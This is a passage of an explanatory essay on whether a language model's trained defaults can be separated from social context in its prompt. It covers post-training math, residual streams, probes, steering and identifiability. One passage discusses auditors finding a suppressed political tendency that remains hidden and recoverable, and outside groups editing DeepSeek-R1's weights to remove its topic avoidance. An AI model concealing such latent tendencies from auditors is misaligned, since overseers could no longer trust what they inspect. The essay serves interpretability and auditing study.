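# Can a language model's trained defaults be separated from the social context in its prompt?

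## What are a trained prior and a grounding signal?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To make an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, developers first train the network to predict text in general, then train it further to answer requests in a certain manner. A model trained to be balanced, agreeable or cautious tends to be so by default, without anyone asking. But people also describe their circumstances in the prompt, the text they give the model, and those circumstances sometimes call for something else. Does the model represent its default and the described situation separately, so that either can vary without the other, or does it blend them? No study seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence comes from related work on factual conflicts, personas, political neutrality and learning from examples in the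 prompt.

### Where a default comes from

In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and, at each token (a word or part of a word), outputs probabilities for the next one. Training adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network computes, to reduce the prediction error. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

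All training after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good replies, so it learns to write replies like them. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole replies. People rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and optimizing too strongly for its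 score makes the language model worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

RLHF and DPO share an objective, and Lambert derives its ideal solution. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, r(x,y) the reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. The trained model should then satisfy

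p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. For two replies to the same prompt, one blunt and one gentle, Z cancels:

log [p(blunt|x) / p(gentle|x)] = log [p₀(blunt|x) / p₀(gentle|x)] + [r(x,blunt) − r(x,gentle)] / β.

If the starting model is evenly split between the gentle and blunt replies, and the reward model scores the gentle one a point higher, the trained model favors the gentle reply by about 7 to 1 when β is 0.5 and about 55 to 1 when β is 0.25. Real training only approximates this formula. Because the prompt x appears in the last term, the effect of post-training can vary with the prompt, and nothing in the objective stops a model from learning to be gentle with strangers and blunt with colleagues. Whether it does depends on which prompts the raters saw and how the model generalizes to prompts that nobody rated.

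Many writers say "RLHF" when they mean post-training as a whole. Lambert traces the habit to ChatGPT, because OpenAI credited RLHF for its success and most of the interest in post-training in early 2023 was in RLHF. *MTI* (2026), a system for profiling the temperament of models, attributes the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to an "RLHF effect". But as Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask*, Meta used no reinforcement learning at any stage of that model's post-training. It ran several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, developers generate many replies, keep the ones a reward model scores highest and fine-tune on them. DPO aims at the RLHF objective, so the label is loose rather than absurd, but a finding about "RLHF" may well concern a model trained without it. Developers have also added steps to post-training.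 In 2026 they commonly use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some merge several specialist models into one at the end.

### What a prompt changes

None of this training happens while someone uses the model, so the weights stay fixed. The prompt changes only the activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. A prompt can still change behaviour a great deal. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts how the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a trivia test rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included worked examples.

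Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the difference as one between two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is stored in the weights and is the same for every user. Contextual memory is whatever text currently fits in the model's input, or context window, and lasts only while the text stays there. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes outside the model and paste them back into the prompt, so the model receives those notes as context too.

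### The gentle reviewer

Suppose a developer has post-trained a model to give gentle, balanced feedback. The model opens with praise, pairs each weakness with a strength, and ends with encouragement. A user pastes in a draft report and explains that the feedback is for a close colleague who wants blunt criticism.

The gentleness is the *trained prior*, or trained default, which is the behaviour that post-training makes likely when the prompt gives no reason to behave otherwise. The term is an analogy to statistics, where a prior is an expectation held before seeing the evidence, and doesn't assume that the model does that kind of statistics. Developers use much the same idea. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act, describes Claude's default behaviour as "how it behaves absent other instructions". One such default is professional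 reticence, which includes not offering its own opinions on contested political topics. The document describes intended behaviour, which training may not produce. Anthropic lists wishy-washy replies, given out of unneeded caution, among the failures it wants to avoid.

The sentence about the colleague is the *grounding signal*: information in the prompt about the social situation, such as roles, relationships, norms or the user's wishes, that should bear on the reply. The last condition matters, because plenty of social detail has no bearing on anything. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, sort additions to a prompt by what they do. Carried over to the gentle reviewer, their categories look like this:

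| Kind of added context | What the user might add |
|---|---|
| Neutral padding | The office moved to a new building in March. |
| Generic social background | The reader belongs to a team of eight. |
| Descriptive grounding | The two are close colleagues, and by custom they review each other's drafts without softening anything. |
| Normative grounding | The same, plus: a reviewer here owes the writer full candour. |

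Only the last two kinds connect the situation to the decision at hand, and even the normative version doesn't prescribe a particular reply. A bare order to "be blunt" is a borderline case of a grounding signal, because it expresses a wish but doesn't describe a situation from which the model could work out how blunt to be, or about what.

A *grounding-based correction* is an attempt to change a trained default by supplying such information, without changing the weights. Here it succeeds if the colleague gets the criticism she wants.

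"Grounding" has two other common meanings. It can mean linking words to the physical world, as when a robot connects "cup" with the cup on the table. It can also mean basing answers on documents, usually ones that a retrieval system has added to the prompt. Türkoğlu describes a test in which a model with a 2016 index of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of 2016's world leaders but only 4% of 2018's. In the same test, swapping the index changed the answers without retraining. Documents and social context both reach the model as text in the prompt, but a document bears on whether an answer is true, and one can check the answer against it. Knowing that the reader is a close colleague doesn't affect whether a criticism of the draft is true, only how best to phrase it.

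### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens passed through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts out representing the token itself. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

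A layer has two parts. One processes each token on its own. The other consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens by reading from the streams of earlier tokens and writing to the stream of the current one. This is how the word "colleague" in the prompt can affect a reply that begins two hundred tokens later.

Researchers often find that a property of the text varies along a *direction* in this space. Tam uses a direction for American party politics in Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 numbers per token. The direction comes from a simple classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and it separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. A new text's score is the dot product of its stream with that direction, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets averaged −0.086.

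In a simplified example, the stream has only three numbers, and we read it at the last token before the gentle reviewer starts its reply. Bluntness varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), where positive scores mean blunt and negative scores mean gentle.

| What adds to the stream | Vector | Bluntness score |
|---|---|---|
| The token's starting vector | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 |
| A layer that post-training altered | (−3, −4, 1) | −5.0 |
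| A head that picks up "close colleague" and "blunt" | (4, 2, 0) | 4.0 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 3) | −0.4 |

The context nearly cancels the default, and the reply comes out faintly gentle. Later layers receive only the bottom row. A weak default of −1.4 and a faint contextual push of 0.4 would have given the same score, so we cannot tell from the score alone which of the two happened. We might be able to tell from the third entry, which has no effect on bluntness but in this toy case holds a small trace of the altered layer. Real streams have thousands of dimensions, and as Elhage and colleagues note, heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap, so there is room to keep the default and the context apart. Whether trained models do so is an empirical question.

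### One set of activations

The toy table cheats in one respect. It gives the default and the context a row each, as though a model came with such labels. The default is a fact about the weights and the context is a piece of text, but both can affect the reply only through the same activations, and they get there together. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, slightly simplified, a head adds to the stream of token i the sum

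Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the stream of an earlier token j, W is a matrix of weights, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives, which the head computes from the streams using further weights. The prompt enters through the x's. Post-training enters through W and the weights behind A. The formula multiplies them, so no part of the sum belongs to the prompt alone. Even the head that picks up "blunt" does so with weights that post-training may have changed.

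Behaviour sometimes shows this kind of entanglement. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but that this advantage disappeared without the request. The effect of post-training therefore depended on the prompt. However, this result covers only the outputs of one early model, and several internal arrangements could produce it.

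Lin argues that SFT and RLHF rewrite the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core, as is often assumed. But his main example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, suggests that a default stored in those weights can still be removed without much damage to the model's other abilities. DeepSeek-R1 avoids certain political subjects partly because of filters on the company's servers and partly because of its weights. Outside groups have fine-tuned or edited the published weights so that the model answers questions on those subjects, and they report that its reasoning survived largely intact. Their success does not guarantee that a sentence in the prompt could counter the same default.

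### Who needs an answer

Social scientists increasingly use models as stand-ins for people, with a prompt that describes who each simulated person is. A default that persists despite the prompt is a source of error in this work. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games of several rounds, such as bargaining. The base models predicted the humans better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Assigning a role in the prompt did not close the gap. With a "selfish" role, base models still predicted better by 100 comparisons to 6. In one-shot games the post-trained models did better, by about four to one. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), eight models played closer to human data once the prompt gave them preference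 profiles measured in real people. The two results are compatible because the second paper compares a model with itself, before and after the context is added, while the first gives both models in a pair the same role and compares their predictions. Context can move a model's default closer to human behaviour and still leave the model predicting less accurately than one that never had the default.

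Movement in the right direction may also depend on the prompt's exact wording. Greiche and colleagues had two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, play a hospital manager who must keep emergency supplies or send them to another hospital. With descriptive or normative grounding, both models responded strongly to whether the hospitals shared a regional supply arrangement, although the payoffs were the same either way. But in one condition, Terra sent the supplies 89.9% of the time under one wording and at most 0.9% under three others meant to be equivalent. This pilot used a single scenario, and the grounded prompts also drew more attention to the arrangement, so emphasis may partly explain the strong response.

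Developers who build a product on someone else's model can often change its behavior only through the prompt. Lambert notes that they use system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, to add context and to "patch behaviors". Anthropic says that when a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses, Claude should be more forthcoming if the developer has written that it assists intensive-care teams, and more guarded if the developer has warned of emotionally vulnerable users. A developer who adds a line about clinicians wants to change one behavior. If the model's defaults can be separated from context, that line could make the model less cautious about doses without changing anything else. Otherwise, it might also alter the model's tone, or work for doses and fail on the next topic.

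Auditors have the reverse worry, that a default that seems gone is only hidden. Tam argues that post-training made Llama politically neutral by cutting the partisan direction's link to the output while leaving the direction itself in place, so the right intervention can bring partisan text back. The gentle reviewer raises the same problem. If the colleague receives blunt notes, an auditor cannot tell from the notes alone whether the model has set aside its gentle default or the context only just outweighs it. The difference would appear later, perhaps forty messages on, when the line about the colleague has dropped out of the context window or a new subject has made it seem less relevant.

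## What would it mean for the two to be separate?

We would have to look inside the model to find out whether the context has displaced the gentle default or only outweighed it. At that level, "separate" could mean at least four things, and the two can be separate in some of these senses but not others.

### Four kinds of separation

| Kind | What it would mean for the gentle reviewer |
|---|---|
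| Decodability | One probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, can tell how gentle the reply would have been without the line about the colleague. Another can tell how blunt the colleague wants it to be. |
| Different directions | Default gentleness and requested bluntness vary along different directions in the residual stream. |
| Independent control | A researcher can weaken the default inside the model, and the line about the colleague still shifts the reply by as much as before. The reverse also holds. |
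| Different components | Some attention heads and layers compute the default, and others compute what the context calls for. |

A probe can learn to detect only what varies in its training data. Researchers can vary the default by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, or by choosing types of request for which a single model has different defaults. For example, a model might be gentle by default about essays and curt about spreadsheets.

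The default and the context can both be decodable even if they lie along the same direction. Suppose a single number in the stream carries all the information about tone. The default adds either −3 or 0 to it, and the context adds either 2 or 0. The four possible sums are −3, −1, 0 and 2, which are all different, so a flexible enough probe can work out from the sum what the default and the context each added.

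Decoding information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens covering the objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing their activations didn't change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that predict a model's behavior. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

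Even when two traits have different directions, changing one can change the other. Researchers often change a trait by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tries to steer two traits at once by first making their vectors orthogonal (at right angles), but some interference remains. For warmth and sycophancy, part of the problem seems to be the example texts used to compute the vectors. Some texts meant to show one trait showed both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. Removing overlap between vectors can also weaken steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for traits such as agreeableness and openness overlapped, and removing all the overlap made steering much weaker.

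*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a problem like the gentle reviewer's. Training or steering a model to stop giving in to unsupported objections can also make it less responsive to good evidence. The intervention then changes both the agreeable default and the effect of the context, when the aim was to change only the default.

The default and the context could be controlled independently even if the same components handle both. One attention head could write the default along one direction and the context along another, and a researcher could then adjust either by editing the residual stream. Some heads seem to serve two purposes. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested base models with prompts that contradicted a fact the models had stored, such as the capital of a country. They removed attention heads from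 Gemma-2b one at a time. Removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the fact, but lowered it by 0.17 when a persuasive paragraph did. Of the four heads whose removal most favored the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case, two had the opposite effect in the paragraph case.

Using different components for defaults and social context would not guarantee independent control either, because later components respond to the outputs of earlier ones. With the persuasive paragraph, removing the head that most suppressed the stored answer raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. These results show that transformers can use the same components for memory and context when the task involves stored facts, but they don't show that this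 happens for tone.

### Contents and selector

A model might also represent the default and the context separately and use another signal to choose between them. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that state that the capital of France is London, tell the model either to follow or to ignore this claim, and then ask for the capital. They argue that to succeed, a model must find the stored answer (Paris), find the answer in the prompt (London), and decide which to give. The two answers are the *contents*, and the decision is the *selector*.

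They looked for these steps in a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had trained on the task with supervised fine-tuning. Replacing the attention heads' outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the decision, but the answers appeared in later layers. Layer 24 mattered for both answers. A selector can therefore be separate from the contents it selects between, even when those contents share a layer.

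For the gentle reviewer, the two contents would be how gentle the model is by default and how blunt the situation calls for it to be. The selector would determine how much weight the context gets. Feedback can be half blunt, whereas a capital is either Paris or London, so the selector might blend the two contents rather than choose one. There might also be no selector, with the two contents adding together.

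### The two-by-two example

To see whether the contents add up, we can compare a base model with its post-trained version, each with and without the line about the colleague. Suppose we measure how often the reply is blunt, and express it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of bluntness divided by the probability of its absence. Zero means even odds. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
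|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 (50%) | +2 (88%) | +2 |
| Post-trained, if effects add | −3 (4.7%) | −1 (27%) | +2 |
| Post-trained, if it mutes the context | −3 (4.7%) | −2.8 (5.7%) | +0.2 |

The *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect of post-training and context differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the starting value is 0 and the separate effects are −3 and +2, which add up to −1. If the post-trained model with the context reaches −1, the interaction is zero. If it reaches −2.8 instead, the interaction is −2.8 − (−1) = −1.8.

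Whether the two effects look separate depends on the scale. When they add in log-odds, the line raises the probability of bluntness by 38 percentage points in the base model but by only 22 in the post-trained one. Someone who measured percentages would report an interaction, even though there is none in log-odds.

Log-odds are the natural scale for RLHF and DPO because their ideal solution adds a reward term to the starting model's log-odds. If the reward model scored gentle replies higher by the same margin for every prompt, post-training would subtract 3 everywhere and the interaction would be zero. Post-training would have to subtract 4.8 to end up at −2.8 with the line about the colleague, which means the reward model would have to penalize bluntness more when the user asks for it. Few raters would want that, so muting seems more likely to come from poor generalization, or from SFT, whose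 objective has no term that preserves the model's earlier response to context.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a similar experiment. Their questions were about everyday decisions, and each had two possible answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side with SFT, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They then tested each model both without guidance and with a description of one side's values and an instruction to answer accordingly.

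With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions when given no guidance. With more training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made this worse. Dierking and colleagues call the first change *default collapse* and the second *steerability loss*, and stress that neither implies the other.

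Their main measure cannot establish that the loss of steerability is muting. It counted a question as steerable only if the instruction for each side made that side's answer more probable than the other. In the invented example, −1 and −2.8 both fail this test. Even a model whose effects added perfectly would therefore lose steerability once its default grew strong enough. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models are often less accurate than their pretrained versions on tasks that depend heavily on adapting to the prompt. Accuracy has the same limitation, since it measures whether the model gave the right answer and not how much the context changed that answer's probability.

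### What behavior leaves open

Even if someone measured the log-odds and found that the effects added perfectly, the default and the context could still overlap completely inside the model. The default could contribute −3 and the context +2 to a single internal number, giving the same total of −1 as two separate numbers would.

A large interaction would not show that the two overlap, either. Suppose the post-trained model represents the colleague's wish at its full strength of +2, in its own direction, but a selector gives it a weight of only 0.1. The result is −3 + 0.1 × 2 = −2.8, the same as in the muted case, even though the two contents are separate and intact.

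Dierking and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing whether a model that fails to follow an instruction *can't* or *won't*. They described one side's values and asked the model which of two answers expressed them. A model won't follow the instruction if it recognizes the right answer but doesn't give it when told to, and can't if it fails at both. Recognition fell about as fast as steerability, and the models also failed at recognition on most of the questions where steering failed. This suggests that the models had lost the content, rather than that a selector was simply ignoring it. But a model that had learned to pick the trained side's answer whatever the question would also fail both tests, even if it still represented the other side. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, though they became worse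 at this too with more training.

They then took the Llama models whose recognition and steerability had fallen almost to zero and trained them only on recognition questions. Both measures rose above 90% on held-out questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. This is good evidence that developers can restore a model's response to context without removing its default, at least by changing the weights, but it doesn't show that they can control the two independently. The recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so the gain in steerability may partly reflect transfer between similar tasks. The measure of the default recorded only which answer was more probable, so the default could have weakened a good deal without the score changing much.

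### How orthogonal directions interact

Even if the default and the context had orthogonal directions and no selector, they could still affect each other. In most transformers, a layer does not read the residual stream as it stands. A normalization step first divides the vector by its length, apart from some constants that do not matter here. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out what this means for a head that tries to read only one part of the stream. If the stream is a sum of a default part, a context part and everything else, the head receives

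x_context / |x_default + x_context + x_rest|,

where the bars stand for length. The default has dropped out of the top of the fraction but remains in the bottom.

Suppose a stream has one entry each for the rest, the context and the default. Without the default, the vector is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the next layer a context value of 4/5 = 0.8. Adding a strong default at right angles to everything else makes the vector (3, 4, 12). Its length is now 13, so the context value falls to 4/13, or about 0.31. The default leaves the context's entry unchanged but cuts the context's influence by more than half.

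Menary and colleagues prove that attention heads can read such parts independently only if the parts are orthogonal and each always has the same length. The overall length is then constant, so the next layer's weights can compensate for it. They expect a fully trained model to have learned to manage the interference in familiar cases, so problems are most likely with unusual combinations. A request for brutal criticism might be an unusual combination for a model trained to be gentle. But the effect may be small. When they perturbed the lengths by up to about 10% in models trained to add numbers, attention jumped to a different token only about 1% of the time.

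Normalization also complicates experiments that remove part of a model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that removing an attention head can shrink the residual stream, so normalization amplifies what remains and hides some of the removal's effect. Researchers can check for this by recording the scaling factors from a normal run and holding them fixed when they remove the head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small while looking for heads that take over when others are missing. Its method found those heads more reliably with the factors fixed, so rescaling did not produce the result. The same check could show whether normalization accounts for an interaction between a default and its context.

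Normalization may hide interactions as well as create them. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, compared four prompts: a neutral one, one with a persona such as Warren Buffett, one with a task such as writing a haiku, and one with both. At each layer, Xu calculated the interaction between persona and task as a vector, then replaced the model's activations with those predicted from the separate effects. In Gemma 2 2B, making this replacement at the last token of the prompt in layer 6 made almost no difference to the next ten tokens. The median KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.0004. At layer 18 it was 1.37. Even where the replacement had little effect, the interaction vector could still be long. Xu suggests that normalization absorbs part of it, but did not test this. The method could be used to compare post-training and context, but the study did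 not do so, because both of its factors were in the prompt.

Normalization is only one way orthogonal directions can interact. A unit in a later layer might output the context's value minus the default's, or zero if the difference is negative. If the context's value is 2, raising the default's value from 0 to 3 changes the output from 2 to 0.

### There is no prompt without context

The column in the table above for prompts without the line about the colleague does not isolate the default, because those prompts still provide context. They contain a request for feedback, a draft, perhaps a system prompt, and the formatting that marks whose turn it is. If nothing identifies the reader, the model may respond as it would to a stranger or a student.

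People who use language models as classifiers ran into this problem early. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) proposed measuring a model's bias by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A", and seeing which label it favored. In one example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. That figure depended on the choice and order of the examples in the prompt, and on the prompt's format. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that GPT-J did better overall when a random English word replaced "N/A", which suggests that "N/A" had a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judged whether a sentence answered a question. With "N/A" in the question and in place of the sentence, the model leaned toward yes, possibly because it treated the two as a match.

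Because the default never appears alone, the division between prior and context is partly arbitrary. Write the post-trained model's log-odds for a prompt with context c as

L(c) = a + g(c),

where a is the prior and g(c) is the contribution of the context. For any number k, we can replace a with a + k and g(c) with g(c) − k, and every prediction stays the same. In the additive case, we could say that the prior is −3, that leaving out the reader adds nothing and that mentioning the colleague adds 2. We could also say that the prior is −1, that mentioning the colleague adds nothing and that leaving out the reader subtracts 2. On the first account the model is gentle by nature and the colleague makes it blunter. On the second it is less gentle by nature and becomes careful when it doesn't know who is reading. Both give −3 and −1. A Bayesian model, in which evidence adds to prior log-odds, has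 the same freedom.

Differences between prompts do not depend on k. Mentioning the colleague raises the log-odds by 2 on either account, and the interaction doesn't depend on k either, because it compares that difference between two models. The interaction does depend on which two prompts we compare. If the neutral prompt said that the reader was a stranger, all four numbers might change. So once we have fixed the scale, there is a unique answer to whether post-training changed the effect of replacing one particular prompt with another, but not to how much of a reply comes from the prior.

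### How many internal explanations fit?

Access to the activations does not remove this sort of ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, adding w barely changes the output, so v and v + w have about the same effect.

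The effects of steering don't determine the angle between a default direction and a context direction. Suppose a residual stream has three entries, and the third has no effect on later layers. A default direction of (1, 0, 0) and a context direction of (0, 1, 0) are at right angles. Steering with (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) instead would have the same effects, but those directions are 60 degrees apart, so we can't tell from behavior alone which pair the model uses.

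Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to extract vectors for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in quite different directions, and in one case in nearly opposite ones, but their measured effects were similar. The effects could also have been similar because neither vector did much at the strength tested, so the algebraic argument is more convincing than the experiment.

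Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the convention used to measure angles. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token. If we stretch the final vectors along one direction and shrink the token vectors along it by the same factor, every score stays the same but the angles within each set change. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training objective therefore does not determine ordinary angles, although unrelated concepts are often nearly orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead measures angles with a *causal inner product*, which adjusts for correlations among the token vectors so that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal.

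Explanations in terms of components have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 parts of the network that each reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that the ambiguity persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the competing circuits may be interchangeable ways of doing the same thing.

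Researchers often test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by mapping its activations to the algorithm's steps, then checking that changes to one have the expected effects on the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect match with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. "Default plus context" and "contents plus selector" are also proposed algorithms, so a claim that a model implements either one means little unless it limits how the model may encode the parts.

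Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which assumes that each part lies along a direction or in a flat subspace. That assumption is not unreasonable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained language model was then known to use a nonlinear representation for a variable that affects its behavior. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also doesn't guarantee that a complicated map will work on new inputs, so testing on unfamiliar prompts can rule out some spurious matches.

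Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls behavior may be good enough. That seems right for a developer who wants a line in the prompt to make the model's feedback blunter and can test the prompts that matter. It isn't enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the feedback will become gentle again in some untested conversation, because two explanations that fit every prompt tried so far can lead to different predictions for the next one.

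## Which tests could show separation, and how can they mislead?

To choose between explanations that fit the same prompts, researchers can inspect or change the model's activations while it runs. A probe can show that information is present in the activations. Adding or removing a direction can show that the model responds to it. Copying a value from one run into another comes closer to showing what the model does in normal use. All these methods can give a positive result for the wrong reason.

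### Probes and their controls

Suppose we want to know whether the gentle reviewer's activations record what the colleague wants. We collect the residual stream h at the last token of many prompts, half requesting bluntness and half requesting gentleness. A linear probe learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and estimates

P(bluntness requested) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

If the probe does well on new prompts, a simple readout can recover the request from the activations. But the credit may belong to the probe, which has thousands of weights and can learn a good many arbitrary labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this with a *control task*. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train an identical probe on them, and calculate

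selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. But the control has to suit the case, because a representation can itself help with random labels. If it encodes which word it stands for, a probe can look up the label attached to that word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task that gave each distinct word a random part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

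A good control is therefore designed to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe could not beat it just by detecting position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

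In the gentle reviewer example, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to detect the word "blunt". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier given only the text. On prompts that used the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, and the text classifier reached 0.73. On prompts from other sources, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Much of the probes' apparent ability to detect harm may have come from detecting how harmful a prompt sounded.

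A context probe faces a further problem: the context is right there in the prompt, so it would be surprising if the activations did *not* contain it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, could read the category of a system prompt from every layer of the instruction-tuned models they studied. They then measured how much each layer's activations changed when they added the system prompt. Their measure was centered kernel alignment,

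CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold one row of activations per token, without and with the system prompt, after subtracting each column's average. A value of 1 means that the tokens stand in the same relations to one another. Persona prompts pushed CKA below 0.95 in about half of the layers, and safety prompts in only 7%. Usama and Chang conclude that models see safety instructions without acting on them deeply. However, if a prompt adds the same vector to every token, subtracting the averages removes it and CKA stays at exactly 1. Steering often adds just such a vector, and it can change behavior a great deal. So the contrast between seeing and using is a good one, but CKA can't settle it.

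Linear probes can succeed on networks that have learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated data with two hidden variables and found that a probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. They suggest also predicting in reverse, from the variables to the activations. In a network of 1,024 units, the variables explained about 99% of the variation in activations after training with a penalty on large weights, and about 20% without any training. This reverse test suits small simulations and the vision models they studied, but tone would explain only a small part of the variation in a language model's activations, however cleanly the model represented it.

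Their other suggestion, to train the probe in one condition and test it in another, applies better here. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the geometry for a probe that tells squares from circles. A probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones exactly to the extent that the shape directions for red and blue align. If the directions are at right angles, the probe fails, and if they are opposite, it mistakes squares for circles and circles for squares. We could likewise train a probe for requested bluntness where the model is curt by default, say on spreadsheets, and test it on essays.

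### Average directions, and how training rotates them

Researchers who plan to intervene often skip the classifier and take a difference in means:

v = mean(h | bluntness requested) − mean(h | gentleness requested).

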